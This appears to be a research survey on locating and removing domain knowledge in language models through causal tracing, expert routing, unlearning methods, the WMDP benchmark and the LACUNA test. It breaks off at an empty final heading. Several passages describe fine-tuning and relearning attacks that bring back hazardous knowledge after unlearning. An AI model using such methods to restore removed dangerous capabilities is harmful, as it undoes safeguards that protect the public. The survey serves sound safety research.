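# Localising and removing domain-specific knowledge in language models through architectural routing

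## Domain knowledge, routing and removal: the basic terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts using a very large body of text. Developers may later want to remove what the model learned from some of that text, such as laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, a novelist's copyrighted books, or private details about a named person. They could retrain the model without that text, but a large training run costs too much to repeat for every such request. Researchers therefore try to find the weights responsible for the unwanted knowledge and delete or change them.

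Whether domain knowledge can be removed from a model depends on how the model came to store it. A *domain* is a body of text with a common subject, source or language, such as virology papers or Lisp code. *Localisation* means the concentration of some knowledge in an identifiable subset of weights, or the search for that subset. *Routing* is the rule that determines which weights process a piece of text, or which weights are updated by training on it.

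### Where a transformer stores facts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, its hidden state, which a stack of blocks then revises one after another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the revision that block $l$ makes to the state of token $i$ as

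$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the feed-forward layer, also known as the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out small constant terms, the feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i ,$$

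where $f$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read this formula as a memory. Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key that matches some pattern in the input, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value $v_i$ the layer adds to the output. The number of key-value pairs is typically four times the width $d$ of the hidden state, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. The two matrices then hold $8d^2$ weights against $4d^2$ for attention, or two-thirds of the block.

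To see what the keys match, Geva and colleagues took 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Some patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while others, mostly in the upper layers, were topics such as television shows. These patterns offer some hope of finding a domain in the weights, but each layer's output combines many key-value pairs, so deleting one pair rarely deletes one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair.

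Meng and colleagues approached the question with an intervention method they call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored individual internal values from the run without noise to see which ones recovered the answer. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention output recovered 1.6.

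These findings are the main reason researchers who want to isolate knowledge usually start with the feed-forward layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on several model families. They confirmed the pattern for GPT and LLaMA models, but found that in models based on Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward layers. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) offers a stricter test for small models, which replaces the feed-forward layer with one that holds different facts and checks whether the answers change to match. A model that had memorised the facts in its attention weights would fail this test.

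### Experts and routers

In a dense model every token passes through all the weights. A mixture of experts (MoE) has many feed-forward networks side by side in a layer, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In the notation of Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, a small trained matrix $W_r$, the router, gives every expert a score $r(x) = W_r x$, and the layer's output is

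$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Here $E_i$ is the $i$-th expert, $\mathrm{TopK}(r(x))$ is the set of the $K$ experts with the highest scores, and the $g_i$ are weights computed from those scores. For example, with 64 experts and $K=2$, the layer uses 2 experts for each token and skips the other 62.

Training a router is difficult because picking the top $K$ experts is an all-or-nothing step with no useful derivative. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, describe the usual workaround. The model multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's score, so training can adjust the scores of those experts. Most such models also need an extra loss term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Neither the multiplication nor the loss term directly trains the router to group tokens by subject.

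Deterministic routing sends each input to an expert by a fixed rule instead of a learned router. Clark and colleagues tested a version that chooses the expert by taking the token's vocabulary index modulo the number of experts. It improved on dense models, though less than their best learned router did. A fixed rule may still be useless for isolating a domain. This one is, because it sends the word "cell" to the same expert in a virology paper and in a prison novel. For removal, the rule has to route inputs by domain, as in DEMix layers, which give each labelled domain its own expert.

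Either way, much of the network is shared across all text. This normally includes attention, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the output layer. Clark and colleagues routed only every other feed-forward layer.

### Why training mixes domains

Training by gradient descent takes a batch of text, computes how the prediction error (the loss $L$) would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on batches $B_0, B_1, \dots$ the weights are

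$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t).$$

A weight that helps to process both virology and cookery is updated by gradients from both, and the loss does not reward the model for keeping them apart. Subtracting the virology updates from the sum afterwards would not fully undo their effect, because each gradient depends on $\theta_t$, the weights at that step, which already reflect all earlier batches. Without the virology papers, the cookery updates would also have been different.

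The mixing is also useful, because a model learns grammar, arithmetic and general science from all its sources together. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a conflict between deletion, which is cleanest when each source has its own weights, and generalisation, which depends on learning from all sources jointly.

Routing can apply to the forward pass, where it determines which weights compute the prediction, or to the gradient, where it determines which weights are then updated. In an ordinary MoE, selecting experts for the forward pass also determines which experts are updated, because an expert that takes no part in a prediction gets no update from it. With a gradient mask, any weight may contribute to the prediction, but the training program discards the updates to all weights outside a permitted set.

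If a text's domain determines only which experts run in the forward pass, attention and the other shared parameters still learn from hazardous text, and some of the knowledge ends up in weights that the developers mean to keep. A gradient mask can stop hazardous text from updating those weights, but used alone it lets predictions on ordinary text depend on weights that will be deleted. Jin and colleagues therefore route both the forward pass and the gradients. Hazardous text may update only a designated set of experts and the routers. On general text, the designated experts get a score of $-\infty$ before the top-$K$ choice, so the rest of the model has to predict that text without them.

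### Three claims about a set of weights

Papers on localisation often slide between three statements about a domain and a set of weights:

- *Activation*: text from the domain activates these weights, or activates them more than other text does.
- *Sufficiency*: these weights, together with the shared parameters, are enough for the model to handle the domain.
- *Removal*: deleting these weights takes away the domain and little else.

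Activation is the easiest sign that an expert holds domain knowledge to measure, but also the weakest. Jin and colleagues observe that the experts selected most often for hazardous text tend to be general-purpose experts that are selected often for all text. To find the experts used particularly for hazardous text, one must subtract how often each is selected for general text. Even these experts also do general work, and the same paper reports that setting them to zero severely damages general capability.

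Deleting a set of components that is sufficient to produce an answer may not remove the knowledge, because the network can also store it elsewhere. Causal tracing bears mainly on sufficiency, since it tests whether restoring a component is enough to bring back the answer. In the Qwen-based models of Choe and colleagues, restoring early attention output had a large effect, but keeping that output corrupted by noise while the rest of the network recovered made little difference. They attribute this to the second intervention suppressing attention incompletely, and found the expected effect when they zeroed the output of five consecutive layers. Redundancy between layers could produce a similar pattern. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also found surprising differences between the results of causal tracing and those of editing facts in the weights.

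Only ablation, which means deleting or switching off the weights and testing what is left, gives direct evidence about removal. The tests must cover both the domain and everything that should remain.

### What counts as unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain text, called the forget data. The rest of the training text is the retain data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the goal as matching a model trained on the retain data only. This rules out some shortcuts, such as making the model answer "I don't know" to everything, which in a sense removes the forget data but also makes the model useless.

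A model can also meet the standard without losing every fact in the removed data. When Ghosal and colleagues trained a model without certain Wikipedia articles, it still correctly answered some questions about facts that only those articles stated, presumably by inference from related material. An unlearned model that fails on such facts has lost too much. Retraining a large model for comparison is usually too expensive, so experimenters instead measure loss or accuracy in four places: on the forget data, on the retain data, on adjacent subjects that the model should keep, and on the forget data again after a relearning test, which is further training meant to show how fast the knowledge returns.

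Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports roughly 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous facts themselves would spread them. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score is weaker evidence that it enables misuse, because building a weapon takes more than answering questions. To measure retained knowledge,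 most experimenters use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Its virology and computer security sections test knowledge adjacent to the hazardous domains.

A score of 25% on WMDP, which is chance level, is a convenient target but strictly the wrong one, because a model trained on ordinary biology and no weapons-related papers might well score higher.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

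Three methods of post-hoc unlearning, that is, unlearning applied to a finished model that nobody built for it, recur as baselines.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget data. The loss has no upper limit, and the updates do not weaken once the model has forgotten an item. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

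Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is their repair. It minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

over the forget data, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the changing model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the ratio of the two falls towards zero, so does the push on that item, and the model degrades far more slowly; as $\beta$ goes to zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent.

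Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, works on hidden states instead of outputs. On forget data, it pushes the states at one chosen layer towards a fixed random vector of large magnitude, so that later layers cannot use them. On retain data, it keeps the states close to their original values. RMU changes the weights of only three layers. A test called LACUNA was built to check whether unlearning methods change the right weights.

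On WMDP the results of RMU look impressive. Li and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, before and after:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The MMLU average hides losses in subjects close to the removed knowledge. Accuracy on college biology and college computer science was largely preserved, but accuracy on virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this to their retain data, general Wikipedia text that gave the method no way to distinguish introductory virology from hazardous virology. Gradient ascent and NPO also damage related knowledge at a finer scale. When Ghosal and colleagues used them to remove single Wikipedia articles, knowledge shared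 with related articles declined about as fast as knowledge specific to the target article.

These methods do worst against relearning. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of their unlearned models, and the classifiers recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. But they conceded that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. They also left later fine-tuning out of their threat model, reasoning that a company serving a closed model can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open model, however, can train it further. Jin and colleagues applied RMU to the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and then fine-tuned it in the standard way on 250 million tokens. Its WMDP biology score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. In an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues on the Harry Potter books,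 deliberate retraining undid gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

How much such a recovery proves depends on the training text. If the text includes the forget data, a model that never held the knowledge will learn it too, so the useful measure is how much faster the unlearned model learns it than a model trained with data filtering, which leaves the forget data out from the start. If the text is unrelated to the domain, any knowledge that returns must still have been in the weights.

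## Whether unlearning methods find the right weights: the LACUNA test

Unlearned knowledge may return so quickly because unlearning methods change the wrong weights. If a method leaves the weights that store a fact unchanged and only blocks their route to the output, further training can reopen that route. Locating the storing weights more accurately would then fix post-hoc unlearning. This explanation assumes that a dense model stores a given piece of knowledge in weights that can be found, and that editing those weights removes the knowledge better than editing others. Several groups tested these assumptions before LACUNA, with mostly discouraging results.

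### Edits that work in the wrong place

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where their editing method, ROME, should write a new fact. ROME changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the default is layer 6, because early-to-middle layers had the largest tracing effects on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues checked this choice separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, trying nine layers in turn. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best at the layers with high tracing scores.

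The correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 almost always succeeded.

ROME succeeds so often that it leaves little variance for the tracing score to explain. The average edit achieved 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every tested layer except the last. But the tracing score still explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance when Hase and colleagues used constrained fine-tuning instead of ROME, and when they tried to erase facts instead of replacing them. They suggest that because every layer adds to the hidden state, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

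Causal tracing may be the wrong search method when the goal is to remove a fact rather than override it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that affect the output from the feed-forward layers where the model first looks a fact up. It hypothesises that robust edits should target the lookup stage, because an adversary could find another way to extract knowledge that is still present in the hidden states. If so, the failure of tracing is only weak evidence about how well a better localisation method could work.

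### Unlearning with the location given

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, dealt with this objection by giving the unlearning method the true location. They first tested existing localisation methods on two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 8 billion, using 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, a tenth of which the models had to forget. Three localisation methods (Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE) each ranked the value vectors in the feed-forward layers by relevance to the pairs to be forgotten, and NPO then changed only the top 10% of the vectors. In the control, NPO changed a random 10%.

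Any unlearning method can increase forgetting by damaging the model more, so a single pair of forget and retain scores can be misleading. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in steps of 5%, plotted forgetting against retention, and used the area under the curve as the score. The random vectors scored 0.529 on the Llama model, against 0.491 to 0.525 for the localisation methods, and 0.582 on the OLMo model, against 0.508 to 0.542.

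They then created a known location:

1. Train the model on the retain data, updating all weights.
2. Choose a random 10% of the value vectors as the target region, and train on the forget data while updating only that region.
3. Unlearn the forget data by changing either the target region or an equally large random region outside it.

Knowing the target region gave no measurable advantage. With NPO on the Llama model, the score was 0.619 for the target region and 0.625 for the random one. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Lee and colleagues also tried training the permitted weights to reproduce the feed-forward outputs of the model from step 1, which had not been trained on the forget data. This worked about as well in the random region as in the target region.

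This is strong evidence that a model's outputs can change in the desired way without any change to the weights that store the knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about removal. When unlearning changes only the random region, the target vectors still contain exactly what training stored in them, and the rest of the model has learned to compensate. All the reported scores come from models tested directly after unlearning. A relearning test might have distinguished the two conditions.

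### Many sets of weights that break the same fact

Localisation methods can find some of the weights that store a memorised sentence. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five methods in two ways. In the injection test, they trained a random 1% of a model's value vectors to memorise one new sentence, kept everything else frozen, and used each method to look for those vectors. The best method, Hard Concrete, learns a nearly all-or-nothing mask that keeps only the neurons needed to reproduce the sentence. On a model with 6.9 billion weights, the 1% of neurons it ranked highest included 36.8% of the right ones, compared with 1% for random guessing. The Activations method, which Lee and colleagues also used, found only 7.9%.

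The deletion test used text that the model had memorised during ordinary pretraining, such as licence terms or famous quotations. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average, but it also damaged other memorised passages. None of the five methods found neurons that served only one passage.

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) report much cleaner removal by working with individual weights instead of neurons. They used small sets of related facts, such as "a house is a building", to train a mask that chose which weights to delete from the upper half of a GPT-2 model. The training objective rewarded the mask for making the model's answers on those facts uninformative, preserving its behaviour on other facts and ordinary text, and deleting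 few weights.

In the smallest GPT-2, the masks deleted about 1.4% of the eligible weights. Perplexity on the target facts, which rises as the model gives the right answer less probability, increased by 591 from a starting value of 162. Deleting the same number of random weights increased it by only 24. With the masks, perplexity fell by 0.2 on other facts and rose by 0.5 on ordinary text. Masks over whole neurons suppressed the target facts even more, but raised perplexity on other facts by 22.

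These look like the removable sets of weights that the sceptics failed to find, but they are not unique. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search for the same facts with different random seeds, the resulting masks overlapped by only 3–4%. For three sets of facts, they compared the masks from three seeds:

| Weights deleted | Rise in perplexity, target facts | Rise in perplexity, other facts |
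|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | 379 | 0.7 |
| All weights in any of the three masks | 1,984 | 44.9 |
| Only the weights shared by all three masks | 7.9 | 3.7 |

The shared weights turned out to matter very little, though they were the natural candidates for a single storage site. Many nearly disjoint masks can each break the model's ability to express the facts. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that several regions work for unlearning.

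After deletion, Bayazit and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a multiple-choice test of common sense. On questions that depended on the deleted facts, accuracy remained 14.4 percentage points below the intact model's when they trained only the output layer, but only about 4 points below when they trained small adapters or the whole network.

### How LACUNA fixes the location in advance

These results make it hard to say whether an unlearning method has changed the right weights. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to test this by treating the weights selected by an attribution method, such as causal tracing, as the true location. Such a test measures agreement between two methods, without independent evidence that either is correct. With the masks of Bayazit and colleagues, the "true" location would even depend on the random seed.

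LACUNA avoids the circularity by fixing the location before the model sees the data. Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 synthetic profiles containing private details of invented people. Each profile appears in several kinds of text, including wiki-style articles, forum posts and reviews, and they added questions and answers about the profiles. They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own mask, a random 5% of the maskable weights, with no overlap between masks. The maskable weights are all those outside the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks.

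They then continued pretraining two open models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens of profile text and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers. Gradient masking restricted the updates from each profile to its group's 5%, while ordinary text updated all weights. Finally, they used instruction tuning, with small adapters in the last two blocks, to teach the models to answer questions about the profiles.

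The 5% figure is a compromise, because neither model memorised the profiles reliably with masks of 1% or 2%. Even at 5%, the models memorised fewer details than they did when profile text could update every weight. General ability changed little, with most benchmark scores slightly above or below those of the original models.

Three of the groups form the forget set and the other three form the retain set, so the true location of the forget data is 15% of the maskable weights. The tests cover email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence. For each type of detail, Boglioni and colleagues selected 100 profiles to forget and 100 to retain, all of which the model had memorised.

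To measure localisation precision, they give every weight a score $s$ for how strongly unlearning changed it, and compute

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\mathrm{in}} > s_{\mathrm{out}}),$$

the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask scores higher than a random weight outside it. A value of 0.5 means that the method does not distinguish the two, and 1.0 means perfect separation. The simplest score is the size of the change. Another measures whether unlearning reversed the change made during injection:

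$$s_i = -(\theta_i^{\mathrm{inj}}-\theta_i^{\mathrm{pre}})(\theta_i^{\mathrm{unl}}-\theta_i^{\mathrm{inj}}),$$

where the labels mark the weight before injection, after injection and after unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues computed several such scores and reported the highest AUC for each method, which favours the methods under test.

### What the methods changed

LACUNA tests three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits feed-forward matrices in a few early-to-middle layers and projects each edit so that it should not disturb selected other knowledge. MemFlex compares the gradients from forget and retain data and edits only the modules where they diverge. For comparison, an oracle, OracleGrad, receives the true forget mask and may change only the weights inside it. Its simple objective combines gradient ascent on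 the forget data with ordinary training on the retain data.

The table below shows the results for email addresses. The forget and retain columns give the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly, so a good method has a low forget score and a high retain score.

| Model | Method | Forget | Retain | MMLU change (points) | Precision (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
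| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

No existing method scored above 0.516 on any of the four kinds of detail in either model. OracleGrad's high precision follows from its design, which ruled out changes elsewhere.

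Precision predicts output-level success much less reliably than the 1B email results suggest. On phone numbers in the 1B model, MemFlex and SimNPO left 1.5% and 1.7% of the tokens correct, while OracleGrad left 6.3%. On email addresses in the 7B model, MemFlex matched the oracle on all three output measures, although its precision was at chance level. The oracle did better on another measure, the probability of the retained answers, which it kept at 99.9%. Under MemFlex that probability fell to almost zero, even though the right tokens were still the model's top choices. SimNPO did the most damage in the 7B model, where it lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points.

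A model could also pass the test without forgetting any particular person's details. Some methods performed poorly when the forget and retain sets covered the same kind of detail, so Boglioni and colleagues always used two different kinds, such as email addresses to forget and driver's licences to retain. A model could then pass by no longer answering any questions about email addresses, which would require no change to the weights that store the addresses.

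To see whether the details could return, Boglioni and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning on memorised profiles outside both the forget and retain sets. They then prompted each unlearned model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forget profiles leaked at least once. Email addresses leaked heavily with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less with SimNPO, and least with OracleGrad. AlphaEdit's leaks were mostly not resurfaced details, because the model had not forgotten most of the addresses in the first place.

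### Whether the oracle proves that location matters

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The oracle's results are consistent with this, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of precision, because OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its objective and training settings as well as in the weights it may change. LACUNA does not report the control that Lee and colleagues used, which restricts the same objective to an equally large random set of weights. If that version also resisted the attack, the benefit would come from the objective or from limiting the number of editable weights, rather than from their location.

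SimNPO's results also complicate the conclusion. Its precision is barely above chance, yet it resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did on phone numbers and driver's licences. In one comparison on driver's licences, the two methods leaked the same profiles, which Boglioni and colleagues take as a sign that some details are hard to forget. MemFlex, with no measurable precision, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. High precision is therefore not necessary for resisting this attack, at least if one ignores that SimNPO reduces the model's general ability.

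The attack may favour the oracle. Like the original instruction tuning, it trains only adapters in the last two blocks, which OracleGrad cannot edit because the masks exclude them. A method that hides an answer by disrupting those blocks is therefore vulnerable to the attack. Even an oracle restricted to the wrong weights in the earlier blocks would avoid this weakness. Fine-tuning the whole model would be a harder and more informative test.

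There is still some reason to target the right weights. When Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a random region, the stored information necessarily stayed intact, which probably makes it easier to recover in at least some cases. LACUNA provides the models and masks needed to test this.

### Whether scattered weights are a fair target

The low precision scores may partly reflect how LACUNA stores its data. Consider a single weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ of a layer to output $i$. Its gradient is

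$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \delta_{t,i}\,x_{t,j},$$

where $x_{t,j}$ is the input activation at token $t$ and $\delta_{t,i}$ is the error signal at the output. Neither factor depends directly on whether $W_{ij}$ belongs to a mask. Since LACUNA picks its masked weights at random, a masked weight and its unmasked neighbours will tend to receive gradients of similar size. A method that follows gradients over the whole network should therefore score close to 0.5, however well it unlearns.

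AlphaEdit is even less likely to succeed, because it builds its edits from patterns that span whole rows and columns of a matrix and so cannot pick out a scattered 5% of the entries. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether AlphaEdit and MemFlex were more precise within the components they can edit and found no improvement, as one would expect if the scattering is the obstacle.

In ordinary training, the same gradient formula determines which weights learn a fact, so gradient-based unlearning would tend to make its largest changes to many of the weights that changed most during learning. LACUNA's masks break this correspondence, so its scores may understate how well existing methods target knowledge that a model learned without masks.

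Randomly placed knowledge can still be found. In Chang and colleagues' injection test, the best method found randomly chosen value vectors at more than 30 times the chance rate. Those were whole vectors, each holding part of a single sentence, and the method trained a new mask for every sentence. None of the three existing methods in LACUNA searches this way. Bayazit and colleagues' weight-level masks would be a natural candidate, but they depend on the random seed, which suggests that they might find weights that break an answer when removed instead of the weights that store it.

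Whole attention heads and feed-forward neurons would have been a fairer target. In preliminary runs, Boglioni and colleagues built masks from them, and the models memorised the profiles about as well as they did with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture. Testing the same unlearning methods on both kinds of mask would show how much of the low precision comes from the scattering.

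### Knowledge that depends on weights outside the mask

A LACUNA mask records which weights the profile text was allowed to change. Those weights may not contain everything the model needs to produce an email address. They act on hidden states that the other weights compute, and later layers have to turn the result into an answer. Before instruction tuning, the models had trouble answering questions about the profiles, although the details were already in their weights. Training adapters in the last two blocks, outside the masks, made the details accessible.

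Ordinary text also continued to update every weight during injection. The unmasked weights therefore adapted to a network that already contained some of the profiles, and the masked weights came to support some general abilities. Resetting the masked weights to their earlier values would be a useful direct test of removal, but it would also undo that general learning.

This dependence explains how unlearning can succeed with near-chance precision. A method can stop the model from answering by changing the masked weights, their inputs, or the later processing of their outputs. Only changing the masked weights removes what training on the profile text stored in them.

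Knowing where unwanted knowledge is stored may also matter less than how much it shares with everything else. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms. With all three, for a given amount of forgetting, models with more disentangled representations lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep. If a model's representations are entangled, knowing exactly which weights store the unwanted knowledge would not disentangle them.

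Boglioni and colleagues accept that memory in dense models may not be very localised. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorises to particular weights or modules during training, instead of searching for it later.

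## What experts specialise in when the router is trained freely

A mixture of experts already has modules, so ordinary training may already do some of the sorting that Boglioni and colleagues want to impose. If the router sent most virology text to a few experts and little other text to them, deleting those experts would remove the model's knowledge of virology. But ordinary training does not directly reward this arrangement, and an expert for punctuation may lower the prediction error as much as an expert for viruses.

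### Routing by subject or by token

Researchers disagree about what routers learn. The reports on two open models, Mixtral and OpenMoE, are the usual evidence against domain experts. They link routing to syntax or token identity, so the word "return" would go to much the same experts in a Python program and in a tax guide. The developers of OLMoE, another open model, report that some experts prefer particular domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain this disagreement.

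Both observations could hold for the same router. Domains differ in vocabulary, so even a router that responded only to the current token would show domain preferences. An expert that handles brackets would receive many tokens from Lisp code and so look like a Lisp expert. Deleting it would also damage the model's handling of arithmetic, citations and other text that uses brackets. Routing counts measure how often an expert is used in each domain, which is only weak evidence of what the model would lose if that expert were removed.

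### Scoring neurons instead of experts

Zhou and colleagues looked inside the experts. Each expert is a small feed-forward network, and its neurons work like the key-value pairs described earlier. For token $t$, neuron $i$ of expert $e$ has an activation $a_i^e(t)$, which multiplies a fixed output vector $w_i^e$. The layer then scales the expert's output by the routing weight $p^e(t)$, which is zero if the router did not choose that expert. The score, called Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP), measures how much a neuron contributes over all tokens of a text sample $D$:

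$$I_i^e(D) = \left(\sum_{t\in D}\left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2\right)^{1/2}\lVert w_i^e\rVert_2 .$$

A neuron scores highly for a domain if the router often sends that domain's text to the neuron's expert, the neuron activates strongly, and its output vector is long.

The study covers six open models with between 60 and 256 experts per layer. It uses nine groups of text: free text and multiple-choice questions for each of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, plus free text for code. For each group, Zhou and colleagues used 64 documents to select the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer, then repeated this with 64 others. The two selections for the same group shared 58–74% of their neurons, depending on the model. Selections for different groups shared 15–24%, and random selections would share about 6%.

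These groups differ by format as well as subject. For the same subject, the top neurons for free text and for multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35% on average. A developer who used multiple-choice questions to locate medical knowledge would therefore miss many of the neurons the model uses to write medical prose.

Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of subject from that of vocabulary by recomputing the scores using only the 6 to 11 token types that occurred in every sample. The overlap between different domains rose, in OLMoE from 24% to 48%, so shared vocabulary explains part of the sharing. But the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap kept 74–91% of its original size, when it would have nearly vanished if routing depended only on the token. The neurons used for these common tokens therefore also depend on the surrounding text.

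The router does not produce all of this difference either. If it did, the neurons within an expert would keep the same order of importance for every domain, and different domains would share 29–49% of their top neurons. They actually share 15–24%, so two domains often use different neurons inside the same expert.

### How domains share experts

A domain's top neurons are unevenly spread across experts. The 10% of experts with the most of these neurons hold 42–74% of them. This could mean that every domain relies on the same few heavily used experts, so Zhou and colleagues examined the neurons that were in only one group's top set. These exclusive neurons make up only 28–40% of a typical top set; the rest also rank highly for at least one other group.

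An expert is enriched for a domain if that domain has a significantly larger share of the exclusive neurons in the expert than in the layer as a whole. For a typical domain, 13–23% of experts are enriched, and they contain 66–83% of its exclusive neurons. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of the router's token-to-expert assignments that go to a domain's enriched experts, first for text from that domain and then for text from the other eight groups.

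| Model | Enriched experts (% of all) | Assignments, own domain (%) | Assignments, other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 40 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14 | 31 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13 | 32 | 11 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18 | 36 | 16 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| OLMoE | 17 | 30 | 17 |

The router selects these experts more often for text from their own domain, as OLMoE reported. But they also process nearly as much text from other domains as an average group of the same number of experts would, which is why other researchers saw no clear division by subject.

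Stable routing is also weak evidence of what an expert contains. OpenMoE reported that routing settles early in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues found that the importance of individual neurons keeps changing after that, even between checkpoints where at most 5% of the routing load moved. In OLMoE, the correlation between neuron rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.34.

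### What deleting an expert would cost

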